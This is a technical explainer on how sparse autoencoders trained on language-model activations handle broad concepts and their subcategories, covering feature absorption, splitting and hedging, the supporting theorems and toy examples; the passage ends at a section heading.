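# Hierarchical features in sparse autoencoders: broad concepts and their subcategories

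## What sparse autoencoders learn, and what it means to keep a broad concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components picked from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or the city of Detroit. They decide in advance how large the set will be, and larger sets generally hold narrower concepts. A small set might contain one component for animals. A larger one has room for dogs and cats too, but it is not obvious what then happens to the component for animals.

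Researchers disagree about how increasing the size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects broad concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that larger SAEs tend to miss or distort broad concepts, and that the problem worsens as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a broad concept that disappears at an intermediate size should return in a still larger SAE, provided the number of active components suits the data.

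### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of d numbers, called an activation vector, which the next layer uses as input. The vector is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is often in the thousands. Much SAE research examines the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Some of it examines embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

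In some layers, each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron, so the simplest way to interpret the vector is to check which inputs make each neuron's output large. This occasionally works, but more often the inputs have nothing obvious in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic".

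The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many features. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, but when d is large, many more can be nearly at right angles, and the interference stays small as long as few features are present at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Superposition may also not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction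 loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

In either case the direction is a better unit of analysis than the neuron. On this view an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_M a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, sᵢ is how strongly the feature is present in this input, and M is the total number of features. M may be far larger than d, but most of the strengths are zero on any one input. Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. A good representation of it should show that the text is about tennis, names two particular players and describes an event in England, and perhaps a few dozen other things out of an enormous number of possible ones.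 There are more unknown strengths than numbers in x, so we can single out one answer only because we know that nearly all the strengths are zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions and that they add. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. "Animal" can be a candidate feature in what follows only if the hypothesis holds for that concept.

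### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the equations are

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

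x̂ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

E and D are matrices, and b and c are vectors of constants. Training determines the values of all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the n entries of z is a latent, and n is the dictionary width, which varies greatly between SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, while Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

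A latent has two parts. Its row in E and its constant in c determine when it activates. Its column in D, the vector dᵢ, is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it activates. The two parts need not match, so a latent can have the decoder direction for "animal" and still fail to activate on some animals.

Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small. The first ingredient is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is some pressure to use few latents. One way to apply it is an L1 penalty:

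loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that sum. Researchers mainly care about L0, the number of latents active on an input, which they normally report as an average over many inputs. But L0 changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and researchers penalize the L1 sum instead. This substitute is imperfect because it shrinks every activation towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly active. The SAE can also reduce the penalty by making z small and the decoder directions long to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1.

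The other way is to fix the number of active latents outright. In the TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues, the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input, so it needs no sparsity penalty and causes no shrinkage. According to Barez and colleagues, values of k between 32 and 150 are common. Experiments also often use two related methods, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

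Neither loss includes a term for human categories. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing vectors with few latents, so a latent for "animal" appears only if it helps with that. A very low loss also doesn't guarantee a sensible dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to practically every point in the space, but those latents would be uninformative.

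### The model's feature and the SAE's latent

In this report, a feature is a property that the studied model represents, and a latent is a unit that an SAE has learned, which may or may not match a feature. The lack of an SAE latent for animals does not show that the model has no concept of animals. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent, because another latent may carry it.

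Researchers often check what the model itself represents with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labeled activation vectors (animal, not animal). If the probe succeeds where the best SAE latent fails, the activations contained the information but the SAE did not isolate it. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information.

Peng and colleagues give two tests for whether an SAE has recovered a feature. The first requires some decoder direction to lie close to the feature's direction aᵢ. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second requires some latent to activate on nearly the same inputs as the feature. Both tests are straightforward on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers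 have to use labels or probes instead.

### Four outcomes for "animal"

Two features form a hierarchy when one, the child, can be active only if the other, the parent, is active too (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*). For example, "dog" and "cat" are children of "animal". Correlation is not enough to make a hierarchy, so "leash" and "dog" don't form one: they turn up in the same sentences, but either can appear without the other.

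Suppose the model follows the linear picture, so a sentence about a dog produces the animal direction plus the dog direction, plus directions for whatever else is in the sentence. A small SAE has one latent that activates on all animals. Researchers then train a much wider SAE on the same data. What might they find?

In the good case, the animal latent is still complete, meaning it activates on every animal. The dog and cat latents have decoder directions that contain only what is particular to dogs and to cats. A sentence about a dog activates the animal latent and the dog latent, one for each level of the hierarchy.

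Alternatively, the animal latent remains but no longer activates on dogs, and the dog latent's decoder direction becomes the sum of the animal and dog directions. The autoencoder then reconstructs a dog sentence just as well using one latent instead of the two in the complete solution. This is called feature absorption, and in the absorption paper Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the loss for a simple hierarchy. It is easy to miss in practice because the animal latent still activates on horses, elephants and frogs. Bussmann and colleagues describe the same effect in a latent for female names that became a latent for "all female names except Lily".

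If every kind of animal gets a latent of this sort, no kind is left for the general animal latent, and it disappears. The dictionary then contains latents for dog, cat, horse and so on, each with a direction that includes the animal direction. Bricken and colleagues first reported this and called it feature splitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define it as the case where the inputs that activated the old broad latent are roughly the union of the inputs that activate the new narrow ones, with little overlap between them. Splitting can be harmless, since someone who finds all the narrow latents can combine them to recover the category, but no single latent represents it any more. Some authors count absorption as a kind of splitting. In this report, splitting means that narrower latents have replaced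 the broad one, and absorption means that the broad latent survives but doesn't activate on some members of the category.

The remaining possibility is that the SAE never separates the parent concept from its children. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has too few latents to give "animal" and "dog" one each, it learns a latent that points mostly along the animal direction and partly along the dog direction, because this blend gives a lower average reconstruction error than the animal direction alone. They call this feature hedging. It is worst in narrow SAEs, so extra width should reduce it, although extra width also makes absorption more likely. Some hedging may persist even in very wide SAEs, because they appear to miss some of a language model's features, and a missing feature can leak into the latents of related features.

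A real dictionary can show several of these patterns at once. For example, the animal latent may not activate on dogs but activate normally on cats, and a parent latent may still activate weakly on an absorbed subcategory.

### Precision, recall and F1

Any latent can serve as a detector for a category. The researcher picks a threshold, counts the latent as "on" above it, and compares the result with labels. Precision is the share of on cases that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's cases where the latent is on. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

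In a made-up set of 1,000 sentences, 200 are about animals: 60 about dogs, 40 about cats and 100 about other animals. Four latents that a researcher might try as animal detectors would score as follows.

| Latent | Animal sentences on which it activates | Other sentences on which it activates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete animal latent | 196 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
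| Animal latent with gaps for dogs and cats | 98 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Dog latent, after splitting | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Latent for living things in general | 200 | 212 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The latent with gaps is almost never wrong when it activates, but it misses half the animals. Accuracy would not show this, because the latent is still right on 896 of the 1,000 sentences. The most common way to interpret a latent is to read the examples that activate it most strongly. This would not reveal that dogs and cats were missing either, because every example would be an animal.

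The gaps lower F1, but a low F1 by itself is not evidence of absorption. The latent for living things also scores 0.65, for the opposite reason, and telling the two cases apart requires looking at precision and recall separately. F1 also depends only on when a latent activates, not on its decoder direction. In the simple cases that Chanin and colleagues analyse, an absorbed parent keeps the correct decoder direction but fails to activate on some inputs, so it would pass a cosine similarity test and do badly on F1. A hedged parent can activate on exactly the right inputs while its decoder direction is off, which lowers its cosine similarity.

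### Why completeness matters

Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature as one use of a good decomposition. If the feature is deception, a latent that fires only on the kinds of deception for which the dictionary has no narrower latent would miss the other kinds, and anyone who inspected only the cases where it fired would see no problem. Gaps also distort accounts of how a model computes something. Suppose that a model answers a question about a dog by using the fact that dogs are animals. Under absorption, the animal latent is off and the dog latent supplies the animal direction, so a diagram of the active latents leaves out the animal concept. A researcher who switched off the animal latent to test its role would see no change in the answer, and might wrongly conclude that the model had not used the concept.

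## Why training for sparsity can remove a broad feature

An SAE can keep a latent for "animal" only if the model has an animal direction. If the model has one and the latent still fails to activate on some animals, the training objective is probably the cause.

### The parent direction in the model

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what a parent direction should look like at the output of a language model. To predict the next word, the model takes the dot product of its final activation vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, and a higher product makes that word more likely. Suppose that adding some vector a to the activation makes animal words more likely and has no other effect. The relative odds of "dog" and "tiger" must then stay the same, so their stored vectors must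 have equal components along a. The stored vectors for "flower" and "car" must also have equal components along a, but with a different value from the animal words.

Now let m be the corresponding vector for mammals. Every mammal is an animal, so m must have the same component along a as the animal vector has. The difference between child and parent is therefore at right angles to the parent:

a · (m − a) = 0

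Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex, with one category at each corner. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or one of their higher-dimensional relatives. Park and colleagues checked this on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. They later added LLaMA-3.

Critics doubted that the right angles meant much. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post, reported finding them "practically everywhere", even between concepts that should not have them, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised the same objection to the simplices. Park conceded in a reply that nested sets of words produce right angles even with shuffled word vectors. But when Park split the data so that the sets no longer nested, only the real vectors kept the right angles.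 This is a fair answer to the objection about orthogonality, but the simplices are weaker evidence, since four points in a space of thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

This geometry concerns the model's output, while SAEs are usually trained on activations from middle layers. Park and colleagues also measure angles with a special inner product, so the raw vectors need not be perpendicular. Still, the geometry supports the premise of the absorption theory, that the activation for a dog contains separate animal and dog parts.

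### How absorption lowers the loss

In their absorption proof, Chanin and colleagues use one parent with one child. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the part particular to the child, both of length 1 and at right angles. Each input contains neither feature, the parent alone (f₁), or both (f₁ + f₂). The child never appears alone. The proof looks at a family of SAEs with two latents and a dial δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

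parent latent: encoder row f₁ − δf₂, decoder direction f₁

child latent: encoder row f₂, decoder direction f₂ + δf₁

When only the parent is present, the parent latent has activation 1 and the child latent 0, and the output is f₁, as it should be. When both are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The output is then

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is also exact. Every setting of the dial reconstructs the data perfectly, so the reconstruction error cannot tell them apart and only the sparsity penalty matters. If p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone, the mean sum of activations is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀. It falls steadily as δ rises, and it is lowest at full absorption.

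In the same paper's toy example, the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. So p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, and the formula gives a sparsity penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. This overstates the saving for most real SAEs, because researchers normally fix decoder directions at length 1, and at δ = 1 the child's decoder direction is f₁ + f₂, which has length √2. If that direction is scaled down to length 1, the activation must be √2 times larger to produce the same output, so the penalty with absorption becomes 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414, or about 0.27.

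| Input | Share of inputs | Complete code (parent latent, child latent) | Absorbed code (parent latent, child latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Mean L1 cost | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mean number of active latents (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty. If the SAE uses two latents to reconstruct f₁ + f₂, the penalty is the combined length of the two short sides of a right triangle. If it uses one latent that points directly at f₁ + f₂, the penalty is only the length of the hypotenuse. The same holds when the parent and child have unequal strengths s and t, because s + t is always more than √(s² + t²). The penalty also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross.

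The gap reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.59 × p₁₁. This reduction depends on how often the child occurs, not on how often the parent occurs without it, so training favors a gap more strongly for a frequent subcategory than for a rare one. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but training them favors a gap for a similar reason. With the gap, a dog sentence uses one of the k active latents instead of two, which leaves the other free to represent something else in the sentence.

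The proof compares only SAEs along one path and assumes that features have fixed strength. If the strength of "animal" varies from one dog sentence to the next while the strength of "dog" stays constant, no single direction fits all of those sentences, and the parent latent may have to stay weakly active to make up the difference. Chanin and colleagues see this in trained toy models and call it partial absorption.

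### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions about the data. The features need not be perpendicular or have fixed strengths, and the reconstruction need not be perfect. What Dorrell does assume is a particular objective, the average over the data of

‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

where the activations z are never negative and every column of D has length 1. There is also no encoder. For each input the theory takes the best possible z, whether or not a real encoder could compute it.

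The argument then asks what must be true at a local optimum, a dictionary that no small change can improve. Its core is easy to see with two latents. Let P be a parent latent and C a child latent that activates only when P does. Their decoder directions d_P and d_C meet at an angle θ. Take a small number ε and move a little of the parent's work to the child:

z_P d_P + z_C d_C = (z_P − εz_C) d_P + z_C (d_C + εd_P)

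Both sides are equal, so the reconstruction stays the same. The parent's activation drops by εz_C. The child's new direction is slightly too long, by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, and bringing it back to length 1 raises the child's activation by about ε cos θ × z_C. The net change in the penalized sum is

−ε(1 − cos θ) z_C

This change lowers the sparsity penalty unless the two directions are identical (cos θ = 1). The hierarchy matters because activations can't be negative. If the child ever activated without the parent, z_P − εz_C would be negative on that input, so the change would be impossible there. In a strict hierarchy this never happens, so the change is always possible, and a dictionary with a complete parent latent and a separate child latent is never optimal.

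Dorrell derives a general condition that covers this case. Each latent's activation is first divided by its mean over all inputs, and 1 is subtracted, so "off" becomes −1. For any two latents in an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must then lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its range is the single value −1, which again forces cos θ = 1. For larger groups of latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the observed points.

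Mutually exclusive categories pass the test much more easily. Suppose category j is present on a share q_j of inputs, some inputs belong to no category, and each category has its own latent. The condition for each latent i is then

Σ q_j (1 − cos θ_ij) ≤ 1, summed over all the other latents j

It always holds when the decoder directions are perpendicular. It also holds for the absorbed code in the toy example, where the latents' directions have a cosine of 0.71 and the sums are about 0.01 and 0.06. The complete code fails because its cosine is 0 and the parent's "off" inputs allow only 1.

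This explains both splitting and absorption. Splitting replaces "dog" with mutually exclusive latents for labrador, poodle and so on. Absorption does the same but keeps a latent for dogs that belong to none of those breeds.

Having too few latents also prevents a clean parent latent. According to Dorrell, if the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction must include some of the labrador direction, no matter how unrelated the two directions are. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described this effect as feature hedging. At the toy model's rates, one in five inputs that contain the parent also contains the child, so the best direction for a single latent that activates equally on all of them is f₁ + 0.2f₂.

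In this theory, adding latents doesn't help preserve the broad feature. Any input that activates two latents with different directions would have a lower loss with a third latent pointing directly at it. With unlimited latents, splitting can therefore continue until each ray of data, meaning each direction from the bias b in which inputs lie, has its own latent. Extra latents can't improve a local optimum once every input's reconstruction error has a length of at most λ. The complete code doesn't meet this condition in the toy example. The penalty shrinks each active latent by λ, which leaves an error of √2 × λ on inputs with both features. A single latent in the direction of their sum would reduce that error to λ.

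Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million ordered pairs, Dorrell found no violations on the kind of web text that the SAE was trained on. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it was on whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was.

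The result fits the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because a single input on which the child activates at ordinary strength without the parent widens the range enough to satisfy the pairwise condition. For the same reason, the argument applies less well to loose hierarchies. "Dog" can appear in "hot dog", and a few such cases may be enough to block the first small step towards absorption, even though absorption would still reduce the L1 penalty on ordinary sentences about dogs.

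### When a parent is cheaper than its children

In the examples so far, each input contains at most one child. But a sentence about a fruit salad might contain apple, banana and pear together, and representing all three takes three latents, while "fruit" takes only one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when using the single parent latent is better.

Their model has a parent direction v of length 1 and a perpendicular direction rᵢ for each child. Child i contributes v + αrᵢ, where α sets how distinctive the children are. An input with k active children is therefore

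x = kv + α(sum of the rᵢ for the active children)

Here k is the number of children active at once, not the k of a TopK SAE. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent, so it penalizes the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations.

A dictionary of child latents reconstructs x perfectly with k latents, at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent latent uses one latent and recovers kv, but loses everything particular to the children. Those k perpendicular pieces each have squared length α², so the cost is λ + α²k. The parent is at least as cheap when

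λ + α²k ≤ λk, or equivalently λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k

For two or more active children, dividing by k − 1 gives the threshold

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children, 0.375 for three and about 0.28 for ten, approaching 0.25 as the number grows. With one active child, the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is α², so the parent alone is never the better code, however heavy the penalty. Both codes use a single latent, and the child's is more accurate. This case matters for language models because a single word usually names only one kind of animal, whereas an embedding of a whole article about a farm could easily contain several.

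Neither dictionary has both levels. A code that used the parent latent and a latent for each active child's particular part would also reconstruct the input perfectly, but it would incur a sparsity penalty of λ(k + 1), which is λ more than the children alone. *HiPACE* also shows that combining the parent latent with only some of the children's parts never beats both of the simpler codes at the same λ. So a heavy penalty can preserve the broad concept in this model, but the dictionary then loses the narrow ones.

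*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that a parent feature replaces its children, the reverse of the usual sense. *HiPACE* notes this difference in an appendix and states there that the threshold does not predict the gaps Chanin and colleagues measured.

To check the formula, the researchers generated data for 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 samples each and a 30% chance for each child to be active. In every combination, the penalty at which the parent began to give the lower loss on at least half of the samples with two or more active children was within 5.3% of the prediction. The check involved no training and compared the same two losses used in the formula. It confirms that the most common value of k can be used in place of the full distribution.

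Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test. They switched from children to parent within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 combinations. The four misses all came from families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent together with latents for the children's particular parts. That is the two-level dictionary that the cost comparison rules out as the cheapest code. (The paper also looks for signs of the threshold in SAEs for Pythia, a small language model.)

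### Which categories one latent can pick out

Cost is irrelevant if no latent could activate on the right inputs in the first place. In a ReLU SAE, a latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the input's entries exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the activation space in two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, whose definition of splitting appeared earlier, work out which concepts such a boundary can isolate. They treat a concept as a set of inputs C, and write X for the set of all inputs. One latent can activate on all of C and on nothing else exactly when

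the convex hull of C and the (closed) convex hull of X without C do not overlap

If a flat boundary has every member of C on one side and every non-member on the other, then every average of members is on the first side and every average of non-members is on the second. The two hulls therefore share no points. Conversely, if the hulls are disjoint, a flat boundary halfway between their two closest points separates the members from the non-members.

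Several latents together can separate C from outsiders in more cases than one latent can. If the concept counts as present only when all of them are active, each latent can exclude a different group of outsiders. The condition is then weaker, because the convex hull of C may overlap with averages of outsiders. It still must not contain any outsider or any point that outsiders come arbitrarily close to.

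Suppose that sentences about dogs, cats and horses lie at the corners of a triangle, and that sentences about animals in general lie at its center. One latent can cover the whole triangle, as long as the non-animals lie clear of it. One latent can also exclude the dog corner, which leaves an animal latent that doesn't activate on dogs. But no single latent can activate at the center and stay off at all three corners, because the center is their average. Three latents can do this together, one for each corner. In this arrangement, a single animal latent could lose one kind of animal to absorption and still respond to animals in general, but it couldn't do so if it lost all three.

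The theorems have different implications for parents and children. To isolate a child, the SAE has to separate it from the rest of its parent, which may surround it or blend gradually into it. If mongrels lie in the middle of the pure breeds, no number of latents active together can pick out "pure-bred dog", since the convex hull of the pure breeds contains the mongrels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that splitting doesn't always fix latents that mix concepts, and they single out hierarchies as a difficult case. A latent for the complete parent includes all the children, so it only has to exclude things outside the parent. If a complete animal latent is geometrically possible and still doesn't appear, the cause must be something other than geometry.

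Failing the exact condition can also be harmless. If a child occupies the interval from 0 to 1 on a line and the rest of its parent continues from 1 to 2, the two touch at 1, so the theorem rules out perfect separation. A pair of latents could still classify every point except 1 correctly.

### From optimal dictionaries to trained ones

These results describe dictionaries that are optimal or possible, but training may not find them. The separation theorems allow any encoder weights and as many latents as needed. The absorption proof shows that the loss decreases along one path, but a real SAE starts from random weights, and thousands of other latents change at the same time. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

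The missing encoder is a particular problem for Dorrell's theory. A standard encoder computes each activation from one weighted sum, without accounting for the other latents' activations. Dorrell notes that this produces the ideal activations when the decoder directions are perpendicular, but d dimensions allow only d such directions. Even if the directions can also meet at obtuse angles, the limit is 2d. SAEs often have many more than 2d latents, so their activations are generally not ideal.

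Whether training favors absorption also depends on the objective. An L1 penalty favors it for every strict hierarchy, while a penalty on the number of active latents can favor the parent when several children appear together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that a lost parent can return, but under different assumptions.

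## When a larger dictionary should recover the broad feature

Peng and colleagues assume that a language model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to learn every atom learns the most common ones, and a larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones. A parent feature is at least as common as any of its children, so an SAE large enough to have a clean latent for dogs should also have one for animals.

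### Features as atoms

The theory has a single postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the activation vector for an input x. The M columns of A are the feature directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any input. This is the linear representation hypothesis with exact rather than approximate equality.

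The directions must also meet a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. For some constant γ above zero, every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries must satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

This means no group of 2K or fewer directions can cancel out. Suppose two different lists of strengths, z and z′, each with at most K nonzero entries, gave the same activation vector. Their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and A would send it to zero, which the condition rules out. The activation vector therefore determines the features, even when M is far larger than the number of dimensions d.

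Theorem 1 says that this description is unique. Take any other set of m directions that meets the same conditions, uses at most k of them on each input and reproduces every input exactly. If the inputs are varied enough, then:

- k cannot be smaller than K;
- if m = M and k = K, the directions are the atoms themselves, perhaps in a different order;
- if m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K.

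Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. A further theorem gives a lower bound on how many directions an input can require when the dictionary has too few. For almost every choice of directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, a dictionary with a tenth fewer directions that still reconstructs every input exactly would need at least 309 of its directions for some input.

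"Varied enough" means that every set of K features has to occur, including sets that contain "dog" but not "animal". Those sets never occur in a strict hierarchy, so Theorem 1 can't show that "animal" and "dog" are the unique atoms of their family, and hierarchies need a separate argument.

### The recovery principle

A real SAE usually has fewer latents than the model has features, and it reconstructs only approximately. Theorem 2 covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and number the features from most to least common. The total frequency of everything after the first m is

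T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

An SAE with m latents recovers feature i whenever

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here, recovery means that a single latent reaches a level chosen in advance, which can be any value below 1, on both cosine similarity and F1. The constant C depends on that level and on K, among other things, but not on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so more features are guaranteed to be recovered, and those already guaranteed remain so.

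T(m) is also the average number of features per input that don't fit in the dictionary. If C were 10, the guarantee would cover a feature present in 2% of texts only once the dictionary left out fewer than 0.002 features per text on average.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The SAE's limit on active latents equals K, and every input contains exactly K features.
- The reconstruction error is within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible.
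- The learned directions, like the true ones, can't cancel in small groups.
- Each feature occurs without any given other feature at least some fixed share of the time.
- The strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without gaps or spikes.

The proof starts with an SAE that keeps only the m most common true directions, which has an average squared error of at most K × T(m). A nearly optimal SAE must therefore also have a small error, so it must reconstruct most of the common combinations of K features well. The inputs with one such combination fill a K-dimensional region. Because small groups of latents can't cancel, the best set of latents can't change much between neighbouring points. Peng and colleagues show that the SAE must therefore use a single set of K latents throughout some ball inside the region, rather than a patchwork of different sets. That set then spans nearly the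 same space as the K true features.

The last step is to find the latent for each individual feature. Tennis is the only feature shared by all the well-reconstructed combinations that include it, so the matching sets of latents share exactly one latent, the one for tennis. Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified the theorems.

### One parent and two children

This argument works for "tennis" because every other feature is sometimes absent when "tennis" is present. It doesn't work for "dog", because "animal" is always present too. Theorem 3 covers this case in a model with N families, each with one parent and two children. Each input activates L families, and in each active family the parent is on with exactly one child, so K = 2L. The theorem assumes that neither child is too rare within its family.

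Let p_i now be the frequency of family i's parent, and let T(n) be the total frequency of all families after the n most common. An SAE with m latents recovers the activation patterns of the parent and both children whenever

p_i ≥ C × T(m/3), with m/3 rounded down

The division by three is there because each family needs three latents.

The proof again relies on what combinations have in common. In a family of pet, dog and cat, the combinations that contain "pet" sometimes include "dog" and sometimes "cat", so they share only "pet", which identifies one latent. The combinations that contain "dog" all share "pet" and "dog", which identifies two latents. One is the pet latent, so the other must belong to "dog". This determines which inputs activate each latent and which plane the pet and dog latents span, but not where in that plane the dog latent points. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees activation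 patterns but not the children's decoder directions.

### Pet, dog and cat with one, two or three latents

Peng and colleagues use the same family to explain why a parent feature might disappear and return. Half of the inputs are pet + cat and half are pet + dog. The directions for pet, cat and dog are perpendicular, and every strength is 1.

| Latents for the family | Decoder directions | Active per input | Squared error | Latent active on the whole family? |
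|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Two | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Three | pet, cat and dog | 2 | 0 | Yes |

If a dictionary has only one latent for pets, cats and dogs, that latent blends all three directions, as in feature hedging, and activates on every pet. With two latents, one combines the pet and cat directions and the other combines the pet and dog directions, so neither activates on all pets. With three latents, the pet feature can have its own latent again. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures "molecules" and the loss of the broad latent at intermediate dictionary sizes "mesoscale feature splitting".

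The table doesn't show why the SAE would learn the last row. Two latents already reconstruct these inputs perfectly, with one latent active per input, so a third can't lower the error. The SAE recovers the parent feature only if the strengths vary, as Theorem 3 requires.

Suppose the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The cat inputs then fill part of a plane, but one latent can only represent points along a single line in that plane. The best line leaves a mean squared error of 1/12. More generally, if the two strengths have the same mean and variance, the error equals that variance. Two active latents can remove this error. With only three latents, having two in the pet–cat plane and two in the pet–dog plane requires one latent to lie in both. The planes meet only along the pet direction, so the shared latent must be the pet latent.

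The effect should be weak when the strengths of "pet" and "cat" both hardly vary, or always rise and fall in proportion, because one latent then already fits the cat inputs well. Using a second latent to separate the two features would reduce the error very little, and the SAE may reduce it more by using that latent for another family.

A larger dictionary won't recover the broad feature if k is too low. An SAE that can use only one active latent per family will do best with mixtures at any width, and extra latents will add more directions between "pet" and "cat". Peng and colleagues suspect that this happened in Anthropic's large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Around a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers at Anthropic found latents for nearby places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, while a smaller SAE had a general San Francisco latent. On the atomic theory, the latents for these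 landmarks have similar directions because each contains the San Francisco direction. A wide enough SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty should give that direction its own latent, and the directions of the other latents should become less similar.

### Rewriting the parent and the child

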